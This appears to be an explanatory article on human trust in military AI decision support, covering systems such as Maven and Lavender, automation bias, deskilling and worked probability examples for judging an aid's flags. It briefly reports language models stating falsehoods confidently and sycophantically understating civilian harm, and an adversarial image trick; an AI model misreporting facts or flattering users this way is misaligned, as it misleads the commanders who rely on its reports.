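# Human trust in military AI decision support and the risk of deskilling

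## What are AI decision support, calibrated trust and deskilling?

An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and offers a classification, ranking or recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to find objects in imagery, draw up lists of targets, summarise intelligence and propose plans. The person who makes the decision remains responsible for it and has to judge how far to rely on the advice. After years of relying on it, they may become worse at judging it. Researchers study this reliance as trust in automation, and use the term deskilling for the loss of an ability through lack of practice.

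### What the systems do

Computers have supported military decisions since the 1970s. The early systems were intricate decision trees whose rules programmers wrote by hand, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Developers have since moved towards training software on large volumes of data.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define a military AI decision support system by six functions. Such a system takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its data with other authorised users, and connects directly to existing military systems. This definition suits large platforms. Wood and colleagues use the term more broadly to include narrow tools, such as a face recognition service that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine,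 or a program from the company Primer that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and condenses it into bullet points.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case that combines the main tasks. Analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. It fuses, or combines into one picture, intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. It then nominates targets by returning a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for courses of action, and the system pairs available platforms with munitions. When new intelligence arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place. The system offers one with a larger blast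 radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against letting the target escape. They make the decision, but the software has already determined which targets they see, in what order and with which options.

Several real systems come up again and again in the debate:

- The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the United States, puts many intelligence feeds on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the forces that could strike them, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains.
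- Israel's Gospel searches drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data for buildings, tunnels and other structures to strike, according to Wood and colleagues.
- Israel's Lavender, in the same account, scores people on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat.
- Ukraine's Delta brings battlefield sensor data together so that users can search it and get recommendations, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe.
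- Aegis and Patriot are American air defence systems that date, in this form, from the 1980s. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that both contain expert systems (programs that apply rules from human specialists) and can fire on incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch that mode on.

Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so descriptions of how it works are still reported claims. Maven is better documented, and its use has grown quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In exercises, roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more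 than 2,000 people.

That comparison is about labour and pace. CSIS, a Washington research institute, goes further and writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions with no loss of analytical rigour, because people can easily review the software's labels. Testing is needed to establish whether people do review the labels and whether they can tell wrong ones from right ones.

### Image classifiers and language models

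Maven contains two different kinds of AI. One is an image classifier, which takes a photograph or video frame and returns a label such as "tank", usually with a confidence score. Maven shows the result as a yellow box around the object. Engineers generally train such a model on examples chosen for one task. It can miss an object, report one that is not there, or mislabel one, and testers can count these errors by running the model on pictures whose contents they know.

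The count applies only to pictures like those in the test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned commanders in a 2025 report that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A classifier trained on desert footage may do badly in a snowy town. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an experiment in which image changes too small for the human eye to see made an algorithm mistake a turtle for a gun.

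A large language model learns from text such as web pages, books and code, and generates text in response to requests. Within Maven, such models answer questions in ordinary language, help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and suggest courses of action. Their outputs have no fixed set of labels and often no single right answer, so one error rate cannot sum up a model's quality. CSET lists the typical faults: a model may state something false with confidence, invent a justification for it, and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and give the example of a model that plays down expected civilian harm because an accurate figure would hinder the mission. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports a Princeton experiment in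 which talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

The two kinds of error can also combine. A former Maven technology chief, whom CSIS quotes second-hand, said that language models can take in thousands of detections from the image models and find patterns in them over time. If one of those detections is wrong, the officer may read it in a fluent summary without the image needed to check it.

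### Where the human stands

Militaries describe a person's place in such a process with three stock phrases. Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) defines them. With a "human in the loop", a person validates each action before it happens. With a "human on the loop", the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", the system can act without immediate human intervention. A Maven user who approves each strike is in the loop, while an operator who watches a Patriot battery in automatic mode and can stop it is on the loop. Defense.info observes that a fast operational tempo favours supervision over case-by-case validation.

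These phrases describe a position in a procedure, and a person can hold that position without thinking much. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. How much scrutiny each target got depends on how many people shared the work and what else they had to do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only advises, on the presumption that advice leaves human judgement intact.

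### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers Lee and See, is the standard account of trust in machines. It reviews decades of research on trust between people and applies it to automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the advice. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs the task under the conditions at hand.

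Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology. A belief ("this detector has been right all week") shapes an attitude, which shapes an intention to use the detector, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, though often they do not. An analyst may accept a target list they distrust because the queue is long, or check every entry on a list they trust completely because the rules require it. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so seeing an officer accept a recommendation does not show that the officer trusts the system.

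Lee and See say people base their trust in a system on three kinds of information: its record (performance), how it reaches its answers (process), and what its designers built it to do (purpose). An officer who knows only that a detector has done well so far has no warning that it may fail on terrain it was not designed for. Lee and See cite findings that trust based on only one kind of information tends to be volatile.

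Defence research has not always distinguished an operator's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as reliability and transparency (how much a display shows of what the system is doing and why). Such features may well make a system more trustworthy, but they do not necessarily make operators trust it more.

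### When trust fits the machine

Lee and See describe the match between trust and trustworthiness with three properties.

Calibration is the overall match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Suppose a classifier identifies vehicles correctly nine times in ten. An analyst who treats its labels as certain overtrusts it, and one who treats them as guesses distrusts it. Overtrust leads to misuse, which is relying on a system more than its capability justifies, and distrust leads to disuse, which is rejecting a capable system.

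Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Suppose three detectors are right 95, 75 and 55 per cent of the time, and an intelligence officer expects them to be right 80, 75 and 70 per cent of the time. The officer's expectations are correct on average, but they span only ten points, while the detectors' accuracy spans forty. As a result, the officer will rely far too heavily on the worst detector and underuse the best.

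Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. A staff officer shows functional specificity by trusting a platform to count vehicles in a photograph but doubting its forecast of the enemy commander's next move. CSET's reason for such doubt is that good models exist for predictions that follow from physical laws but not for predictions about human interaction. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen. An air defence operator shows it by trusting the radar track less once the enemy starts jamming and more again when the jamming stops.

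Calibrated trust, in the broad sense that covers all three properties, rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness across systems, conditions and single cases. People don't have to be suspicious by nature to have it. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest tentatively that people who trust readily may also adjust their trust better.

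### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Kahn and colleagues describe two resulting errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a strike on a "missile launcher" that a careful look at the image would have shown to be a water tanker. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a radar operator ignores a faint track that set off no alarm. Omission errors are harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows when someone should have acted.

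More accurate software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of a system that is nearly always right have little reason to keep checking it and little experience of what its failures look like. The total number of mistakes may still fall, because there are fewer wrong recommendations to accept.

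Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues count the case of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a rejection of correct output from the ship's Aegis system. They also stress that automation bias and algorithm aversion are separate tendencies, so a person without automation bias may not be averse to algorithms either, and may give the advice the weight it deserves.

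### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the loss of an ability that a person or organisation once had. An imagery analyst who read radar pictures by eye for ten years and then spent five approving a classifier's labels may have deskilled. A lieutenant who joined after the classifier arrived and never learned to read the pictures by eye has failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it. Medical writers call this "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the term to Berzin and Topol, who also describe a third risk, "mis-skilling", in which a person learns the tool's mistakes. For example, an analyst whose software regularly mislabels a certain farm truck as a military vehicle may come to make the same error.

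The older analyst needs to practise a skill he once had, while the lieutenant needs to learn it for the first time from somebody who still has it. Testing the same person before and after a tool is introduced can reveal deskilling, but only a comparison with people who trained without the tool can reveal a failure to acquire the skill.

In armies, the worry about deskilling covers staff work as well as perception. A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that when officers let AI frame problems and generate options, their skill shifts from thinking to supervising outputs. If 20 people can do what 2,000 did, there will also be far fewer posts where people can learn the work by doing it.

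### How reliance and skill affect each other

An officer needs an independent idea of the right answer to see that a recommendation is wrong, and that idea comes largely from doing the task. Someone who leaves the task to the system gets less practice and so catches fewer of its errors. The system then seems more reliable than it is, which gives them a reason to rely on it more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in industrial automation in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. It argues that people need solid knowledge of the field to take over when automation fails, and that habitual users may never build that knowledge. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related problem, in which operators who only supervise lose situational awareness.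 This can happen within a single shift, even to someone whose skill is intact.

The argument that people do not notice their own loss of skill is better developed than the evidence for it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, cite findings that people detect fewer AI errors as their reliance grows, while their confidence does not change. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, also raise the possibility that users do not notice their own decline, but their paper is theoretical. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a survey conducted in three waves. By the third wave, participants' confidence in solving difficult problems alone and in checking AI answers to them had fallen substantially.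 They did sense a change, but the survey measured their confidence, which is a poor substitute for a test of skill.

None of this comes from armed forces, and even in medicine the evidence of deskilling is limited. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that trainees who learn ultrasound only with AI may never be able to recognise its mistakes, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that the field evidence for AI deskilling in any profession consists of one contested study of colonoscopy, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational results.

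Even if people lose the skill, a commander can still learn how accurate a system is overall from someone else's record of its hits and misses. Reading that record takes no skill at the task, and it can also show that one detector is better than another. But the record gives only an average, so someone who can still read the image has to judge whether a particular yellow box surrounds a missile launcher or a water tanker.

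## How far should an operator rely on a recommendation?

How far an operator should rely on a recommendation depends on how often the system is wrong, how common the thing it looks for is, and how serious each kind of mistake is. In an invented example, an air defence operator watches radar tracks, each representing one aircraft. Two per cent of the tracks are hostile. An AI aid flags the tracks it classifies as hostile. In tests it flagged 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of harmless ones. It has just flagged a track, and the operator has to decide whether to fire.

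### How much a flag is worth

Of every 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile and 980 are harmless. The aid flags 19 of the hostile tracks and 49 of the harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged track is hostile is 19 out of 68, or about 28 per cent. The operator needs this figure, which is easily confused with the share of hostile tracks that get flagged, 95 per cent. The probability is so much lower because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5 per cent error rate among them produces most of the flags.

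A missing flag is much stronger evidence than a flag. Of the 932 tracks the aid leaves unflagged, only one is hostile, or about 0.1 per cent. The operator can therefore rely on the aid heavily to set tracks aside, but much less to pick out targets. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The aid classifies 95 per cent of all tracks correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent without finding a single hostile track.

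The share of hostile tracks, or base rate, also varies with the situation. During a large raid in which 20 per cent of tracks are hostile, an aircraft flagged by the same aid has an 83 per cent chance of being hostile. On a quiet day, when 0.2 per cent are hostile, the chance is less than 4 per cent. The operator therefore has to adjust how far to rely on a flag, even though the software is the same.

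### Whether a second source adds anything

Suppose a second sensor picks up the aircraft's radio emissions. It gives a hostile reading for 80 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so the reading is eight times as likely if the aircraft is hostile. This number, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds that the track is hostile. Those odds are 19 to 49 after the flag, so a hostile reading from the second sensor raises them to 152 to 49, a probability of about 76 per cent.

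The multiplication is valid only if the two sources' errors are independent. Suppose the second source is another program that reads the same radar data in much the same way. If the aid misclassified an airliner that had strayed off its route, the second program will too, so their agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 28 per cent. An operator who multiplied by eight anyway would put it at 76 per cent. If the sources overlap only in part, the true figure is somewhere in between.

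An intelligence officer who has read the intercepts and then takes a summary of them as confirmation is counting the same information twice. Radar engineers call this "data incest", according to *Radar networks* (2020), a review of the field, and some fusion methods remove it by tracing reports back to a common origin. People have no built-in way to do this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes the same mistake by treating an AI system's advice as independent of what they already know. In the model, when the overlap is moderate and the system is weak, the person decides worse with the advice than without it, even though the advice contains some new information.

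Agreement among several language models is also weak confirmation, because they often make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

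A simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) has fourteen advisers that are each right 70 per cent of the time. When all fourteen are wrong together, the staff officer still sees unanimous advice. This happens about once in 20 million questions if their errors are independent, but about once in 66 in the simulation with a correlation of 0.5.

### How sure is sure enough?

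Let p be the probability that the track is hostile. If the operator fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false engagement, meaning an attack on a harmless aircraft. If the operator holds fire, it is p times the cost of a miss, meaning a hostile aircraft that gets through. Firing has the lower expected cost when p is above this threshold:

p* = cost of a false engagement / (cost of a false engagement + cost of a miss)

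If a false engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for engaging is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 per cent. The flag alone gives a probability of 28 per cent, and the flag with the independent sensor gives 76, so the operator should hold fire in both cases. A further independent source with a likelihood ratio of 3 would bring the probability just past 90. If a miss is instead nine times as bad as a false engagement, because the track is heading for a crowded ship, the threshold drops to 10 per cent and the flag alone is enough to justify engaging.

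Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract legal discussions usually treat the certainty an attacker needs as a single threshold. The formula gives a reason for that threshold to vary with the stakes, but it can't settle whether an attack is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must make the legal determinations, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, though they may take a system's output into account. A commander also has to set the cost ratio rather than take it from the system, and does so implicitly in any decision to fire or hold.

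Operators may also weigh the consequences for themselves. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker for whom all errors are equally bad. The worker's best rule is to take the AI's answer whenever their own chance of being right is below the AI's accuracy. If the worker expects a penalty for being seen to rely on AI, they will reject some advice that would have made them more accurate. An operator who fears blame for trusting a machine would use a different threshold from the one the commander intended.

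### When checking is worth the delay

A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. With the 90 per cent threshold for firing, the emissions sensor cannot change the decision on its own, because even a hostile reading leaves the operator only 76 per cent confident that the target is hostile. The sensor is useful only if the operator can then consult another source.

Now suppose a fighter pilot can fly up and identify the aircraft without error, but this takes several minutes. Of the 68 flagged tracks, 19 are hostile and 49 are harmless. If a false engagement counts as 9 units of harm and a miss as 1, firing at all of them does 441 units of harm and holding fire does 19. The operator would hold fire even without the pilot, so waiting loses nothing, and each hostile aircraft the pilot identifies in time reduces the harm.

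With the harms reversed, firing at all 68 aircraft causes 49 units of harm and holding fire causes 171, so the operator would fire on the flag. Waiting for the pilot's check would spare the 49 harmless aircraft but give the 19 raiders time to strike. If a share d of the raiders strike during the delay, waiting causes 171 × d units of harm, so the check is worth the delay if d is below about 29 per cent.

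This calculation assumes a perfect check of a fixed length, but in most human review, someone looks for an error for as long as seems worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models that kind of review for AI-drafted documents. In the model, the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent, quickly at first and then more slowly. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes and missing it adds 600 minutes of later work, checking saves time on average whenever more than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error.

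In the model, as long as the AI's error rate is above that limit, a reviewer who knows the true rate and chooses the best checking time lets errors through in 0.85 per cent of drafts, however accurate the AI is. When the AI improves, the reviewer checks less, so the work gets faster but the final error rate stays the same. Making errors easier to find lowers the final error rate. If targeting works the same way, buying a better classifier may speed up an army's analysts without reducing the number of wrong targets. Giving analysts the original image beside each label may reduce that number.

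In this model, a reviewer loses more time by trusting too much than by trusting too little. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose about 33 minutes per task once later losses are included, while one who believes they are ten times more common loses about 7. Lijo tested the effect of excess trust only on an AI reviewer, and human reviewers might behave differently. When the AI's instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none.

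A unit needs a great deal of evidence before it stops checking recommendations altogether. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below a given limit, it needs a run of correct results about as long as 3 divided by that limit. That means 352 checked cases for a limit of 0.85 per cent, and about 3,000 for a limit of one error in a thousand. The cases also have to resemble the ones the unit will face. Checks help build this record, so some are worth making even when they are unlikely to change the case at hand. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn how good an AI really is only when they verify its answers, and who otherwise get a noisy signal that is too favourable.

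Which stages the operator checks also matters. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process into legal qualification (which kinds of people or objects count as targets), classification, and identification and location, and argues that verification has to cover every stage. Checking a target's location carefully can't correct a mistaken rule about who is a fighter. If each stage were right 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right only about 86 per cent of the time.

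### When a person and an aid beat either alone

People who can't tell an aid's good advice from bad do best to follow it every time, if it is more accurate than they are. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier study in which students steered a simulated ship with an aid that was right 87 per cent of the time about which way to turn. The students took its advice 71 per cent of the time, and when they did, they missed the other ship by more than twice the distance as when they didn't. With two options and no idea which advice was wrong, following the aid 87 per cent of the time would have given them about 77 per cent correct answers, ten points fewer than always following it.

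An operator who always follows an aid can only do as well as the aid, though. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. An operator also needs this ability to do better than a good aid.

Overruling a decision aid improves an air defence operator's accuracy only if the operator is right more than half the time when doing so. Suppose the operator and the aid disagree about 100 tracks, and the aid is right about 60 of them. Always following the aid gives 60 correct answers. If the operator overrules it on 30 tracks and is right about 20 of those, the total rises to 70. If the operator is right about only 12 of the 30, the total falls to 54.

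*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general rule. If a human-AI pair never rejects an answer on which both agree, it outperforms both members only if the one it sides with in a disagreement is usually right. This must hold separately for the cases where it sides with the person and those where it sides with the AI. The rule counts all errors as equal, so an air defence unit would still have to weigh false engagements against misses.

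Campagner and colleagues examined seven studies of clinicians, and the clinician and AI together did better than either alone in only three. In the other four, clinicians seem to have relied on the AI too little, judging by the paper's own counts. In a study of knee scans, for example, radiologists dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but kept a wrong answer against the AI's correct one 238 times. The other three failures show the same pattern, perhaps because the clinicians in all four studies had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

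*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger review, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly in 81 per cent of images and the AI in 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. This difference is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

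Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same team has since built an automated review of generative AI, in which AI agents find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Human checks of the agents' work were small, but the pattern matches the 2024 review, which people compiled by hand. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though the analysis can't show that this division caused the gain.

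These averages may understate what practised users could achieve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included feedback, and the human–AI pairs in those papers did somewhat better relative to the human or the AI alone, whichever performed best. This evidence is tentative, and no study deliberately varied feedback.

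The comparison with AI alone matters less for armed forces, because law and policy require a person in many of these decisions. But the reviews suggest that adding a person improves a system's accuracy only where that person knows something the system doesn't, or judges some cases better. A reviewer with the same data, less skill and no time would probably make a strong classifier's results slightly less accurate, though there may be other reasons to have a reviewer.

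### Why test figures may not hold in war

All the calculations so far assume that the aid's error rates in the field match those in the test. The table shows what happens to the invented aid if they don't.

| Situation | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Chance a flagged track is hostile | Hostile tracks missed per 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 95% | 5% | 28% | 1 |
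| New terrain causes more false alarms | 95% | 15% | 11% | 1 |
| Enemy imitates civilian flights | 50% | 5% | 17% | 10 |
| Both | 50% | 15% | 6% | 10 |

Unlike new terrain, which makes a flag less reliable, deception mainly reduces the reliability of a missing flag, which had been the aid's strong point. A deceptive enemy also chooses the cases in which the aid is weakest, so its average performance on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its performance on the tracks that matter most. Kuntz (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the US Department of Defense lacks tools to predict the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms. A confidence score does not reveal the problem either. Oktenli points out in the opinion piece *Military AI* that a score of 87 per cent means almost nothing outside the conditions in which engineers validated the system, yet looks the same on the screen.

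Operators could correct for such changes if they quickly learned which flags were wrong, but in war they rarely can. If the operator holds fire and the aircraft flies away, nobody may ever find out what it was. After a strike on a building, the evidence may lie under rubble in enemy territory. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Learning is also harder when hostile tracks are rare. If 2 per cent of tracks are hostile, 1,000 tracks provide only 20 chances to see whether the aid misses a hostile one, and in peacetime there may be none. Exercises can provide such chances, but only with the kinds of deception their designers think of.

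### Can "fit" replace reliability?

A generated plan is harder to judge than a classification, because there may be no correct answer to compare it with. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that past reliability is a sound basis for trusting a classifier, because people can check whether an object it labeled a tank was one. Pfaff considers it a poor basis for trusting a plan or a forecast of enemy intent, because the best available plan may still fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

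Pfaff proposes judging such systems by "fit", meaning how well the people, software and data together suit the environment they work in. Representational fit covers whether the system shows relevant conditions accurately and clearly. Inferential fit covers whether its explanations are plausible, consistent and useful for action. Output fit covers whether good decisions follow, and adaptive fit covers whether feedback improves them. In a shorter commentary, *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) adds that staffs should reassess all four in every decision cycle and watch for drift. Judging fit draws attention to problems that a test of the model alone would miss, such as a display that overwhelms its users or a network that the enemy can locate by its signals.

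Fit is less convincing as a replacement for reliability, though, because several of its measures are measures of accuracy. Fidelity is how closely the system's picture matches reality. For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the system flags. The invented aid, with 28 per cent of its flags correct and 95 per cent of real cases flagged, would score about 0.43. Another measure compares a hypothesis with the commander's "action threshold", which again requires p* and some estimate of probability.

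The measures that are new depend heavily on human judgement. Staff officers would score how plausible a hypothesis is and how well it agrees with what they already know. A false account of the enemy's intentions could score well if it were fluent and consistent. If the officers formed their picture of the battlefield from the same system, their approval is not independent evidence, just as a second program that reads the same radar data does not provide independent confirmation. Pfaff also acknowledges that a decision can be fully assessed only after it is carried out. Fit therefore suffers from the same shortage of feedback as reliability, because a commander must decide before the result can be scored.

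The argument about failed plans is also weaker than it seems. One dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain, but a hundred such forecasts can show whether the forecaster is any good. In the same way, staffs can record a system's predictions of enemy moves and score them once the moves are known. They can check the factual parts of a plan, such as fuel, distances and bridge capacities, and count the errors. They can also test plans made with and without the system against a capable opponent in wargames, with umpires who don't know which is which. A wargame result holds only so far as the game resembles the war, but it lets staffs compare the plans before anyone acts on them. Such tests are needed because Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on experiments at the Army War College, questions whether language models in their current role suit operational and strategic planning.

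## How are trust and reliance measured?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers measure it mainly with questionnaires. They measure reliance by recording what people do. To judge whether an operator relies on a system well, they also need to know whether the system's advice was right.

### Questionnaires

The usual trust questionnaire is the one Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system", from 1 to 7. Researchers either combine the answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on several AI applications and found it valid but often too long when people have to answer repeatedly, so they produced a three-item version. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores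 on both versions changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and that the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

Later questionnaires divide trust into parts or use a different type of question. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes one with 19 items in five groups, including competence, familiarity and understanding. An officer can use it to rate a system as competent but hard to understand. In another, designed to measure trust in robots, people estimate the percentage of the time the robot will meet certain criteria.

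Trust is easier to compare with a system's test record when operators estimate the system's accuracy as a percentage. If an operator expects a detector to be right 95 per cent of the time and it was right 80 per cent of the time in tests, the operator overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. A trust rating of 5.5 out of 7 cannot be compared directly with test accuracy. It can show that an operator trusts one system more than another, or that trust fell after an error, but not whether the operator trusts the system too much.

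### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases where a person's final answer matches the advice. It also counts cases where the person would have given the same answer without the advice. Suppose an air defence operator classifies 100 tracks as hostile or harmless, then sees an aid's classifications and can change each answer. The operator's first answer matches the aid's on 60 tracks. On the other 40, the operator switches to the aid's answer 30 times. The agreement rate is 90 per cent, but it would have been 60 per cent even if the operator had ignored the aid.

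The switching rate leaves out the cases in which the two agreed from the start:

switching rate = switches to the advice / initial disagreements

Here it is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. This is a better measure of the aid's influence, but it does not show whether that influence was good.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

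If an intelligence officer first estimates that 200 soldiers are in a town, then sees a system's estimate of 300 and settles on 275, the officer has given the advice a weight of 0.75. If the true number is 220, the officer's error has grown from 20 to 55. The weight would be the same if the true number were 290, although the advice would then have helped. The weight can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero.

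### Switching at the right times

To find out whether an operator relies on the right advice, researchers have to score the two kinds of disagreement separately. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for this:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

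Suppose the aid was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements and the operator was right in the other 10. The operator switched to the aid's answer in 24 of the 30, so relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80. The operator also switched in 6 of the 10 and kept the correct first answer in the other 4, so relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

The operator gets 24 + 4 = 28 answers right, but would have got 30 by always following the aid. The operator still looks well calibrated, because the switching rate of 75 per cent equals the aid's accuracy in these disagreements. The table compares this operator with others who face the same 40 disagreements.

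| Operator | Switching rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator in the example | 75% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 28 |
| Switches only when the aid is right | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40 |
| Switches every time the aid is wrong, and 20 times when it is right | 75% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 20 |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30 |
| Never follows the aid | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

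Three operators with the same switching rate get 20, 28 and 40 answers right, so a switching rate that matches the aid's accuracy is no evidence of good judgement.

The two scores also help to explain overall accuracy. If the operator never changes an answer that the aid agrees with, then:

final accuracy = share both got right + (share only the aid got right × relative AI reliance) + (share only the operator got right × relative self-reliance)

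If the operator and the aid were both right on 54 of the 60 tracks they agreed on, the operator's final accuracy is 0.54 + (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.40), or 82 per cent. Alone, the operator would have scored 64 per cent and the aid 84 per cent.

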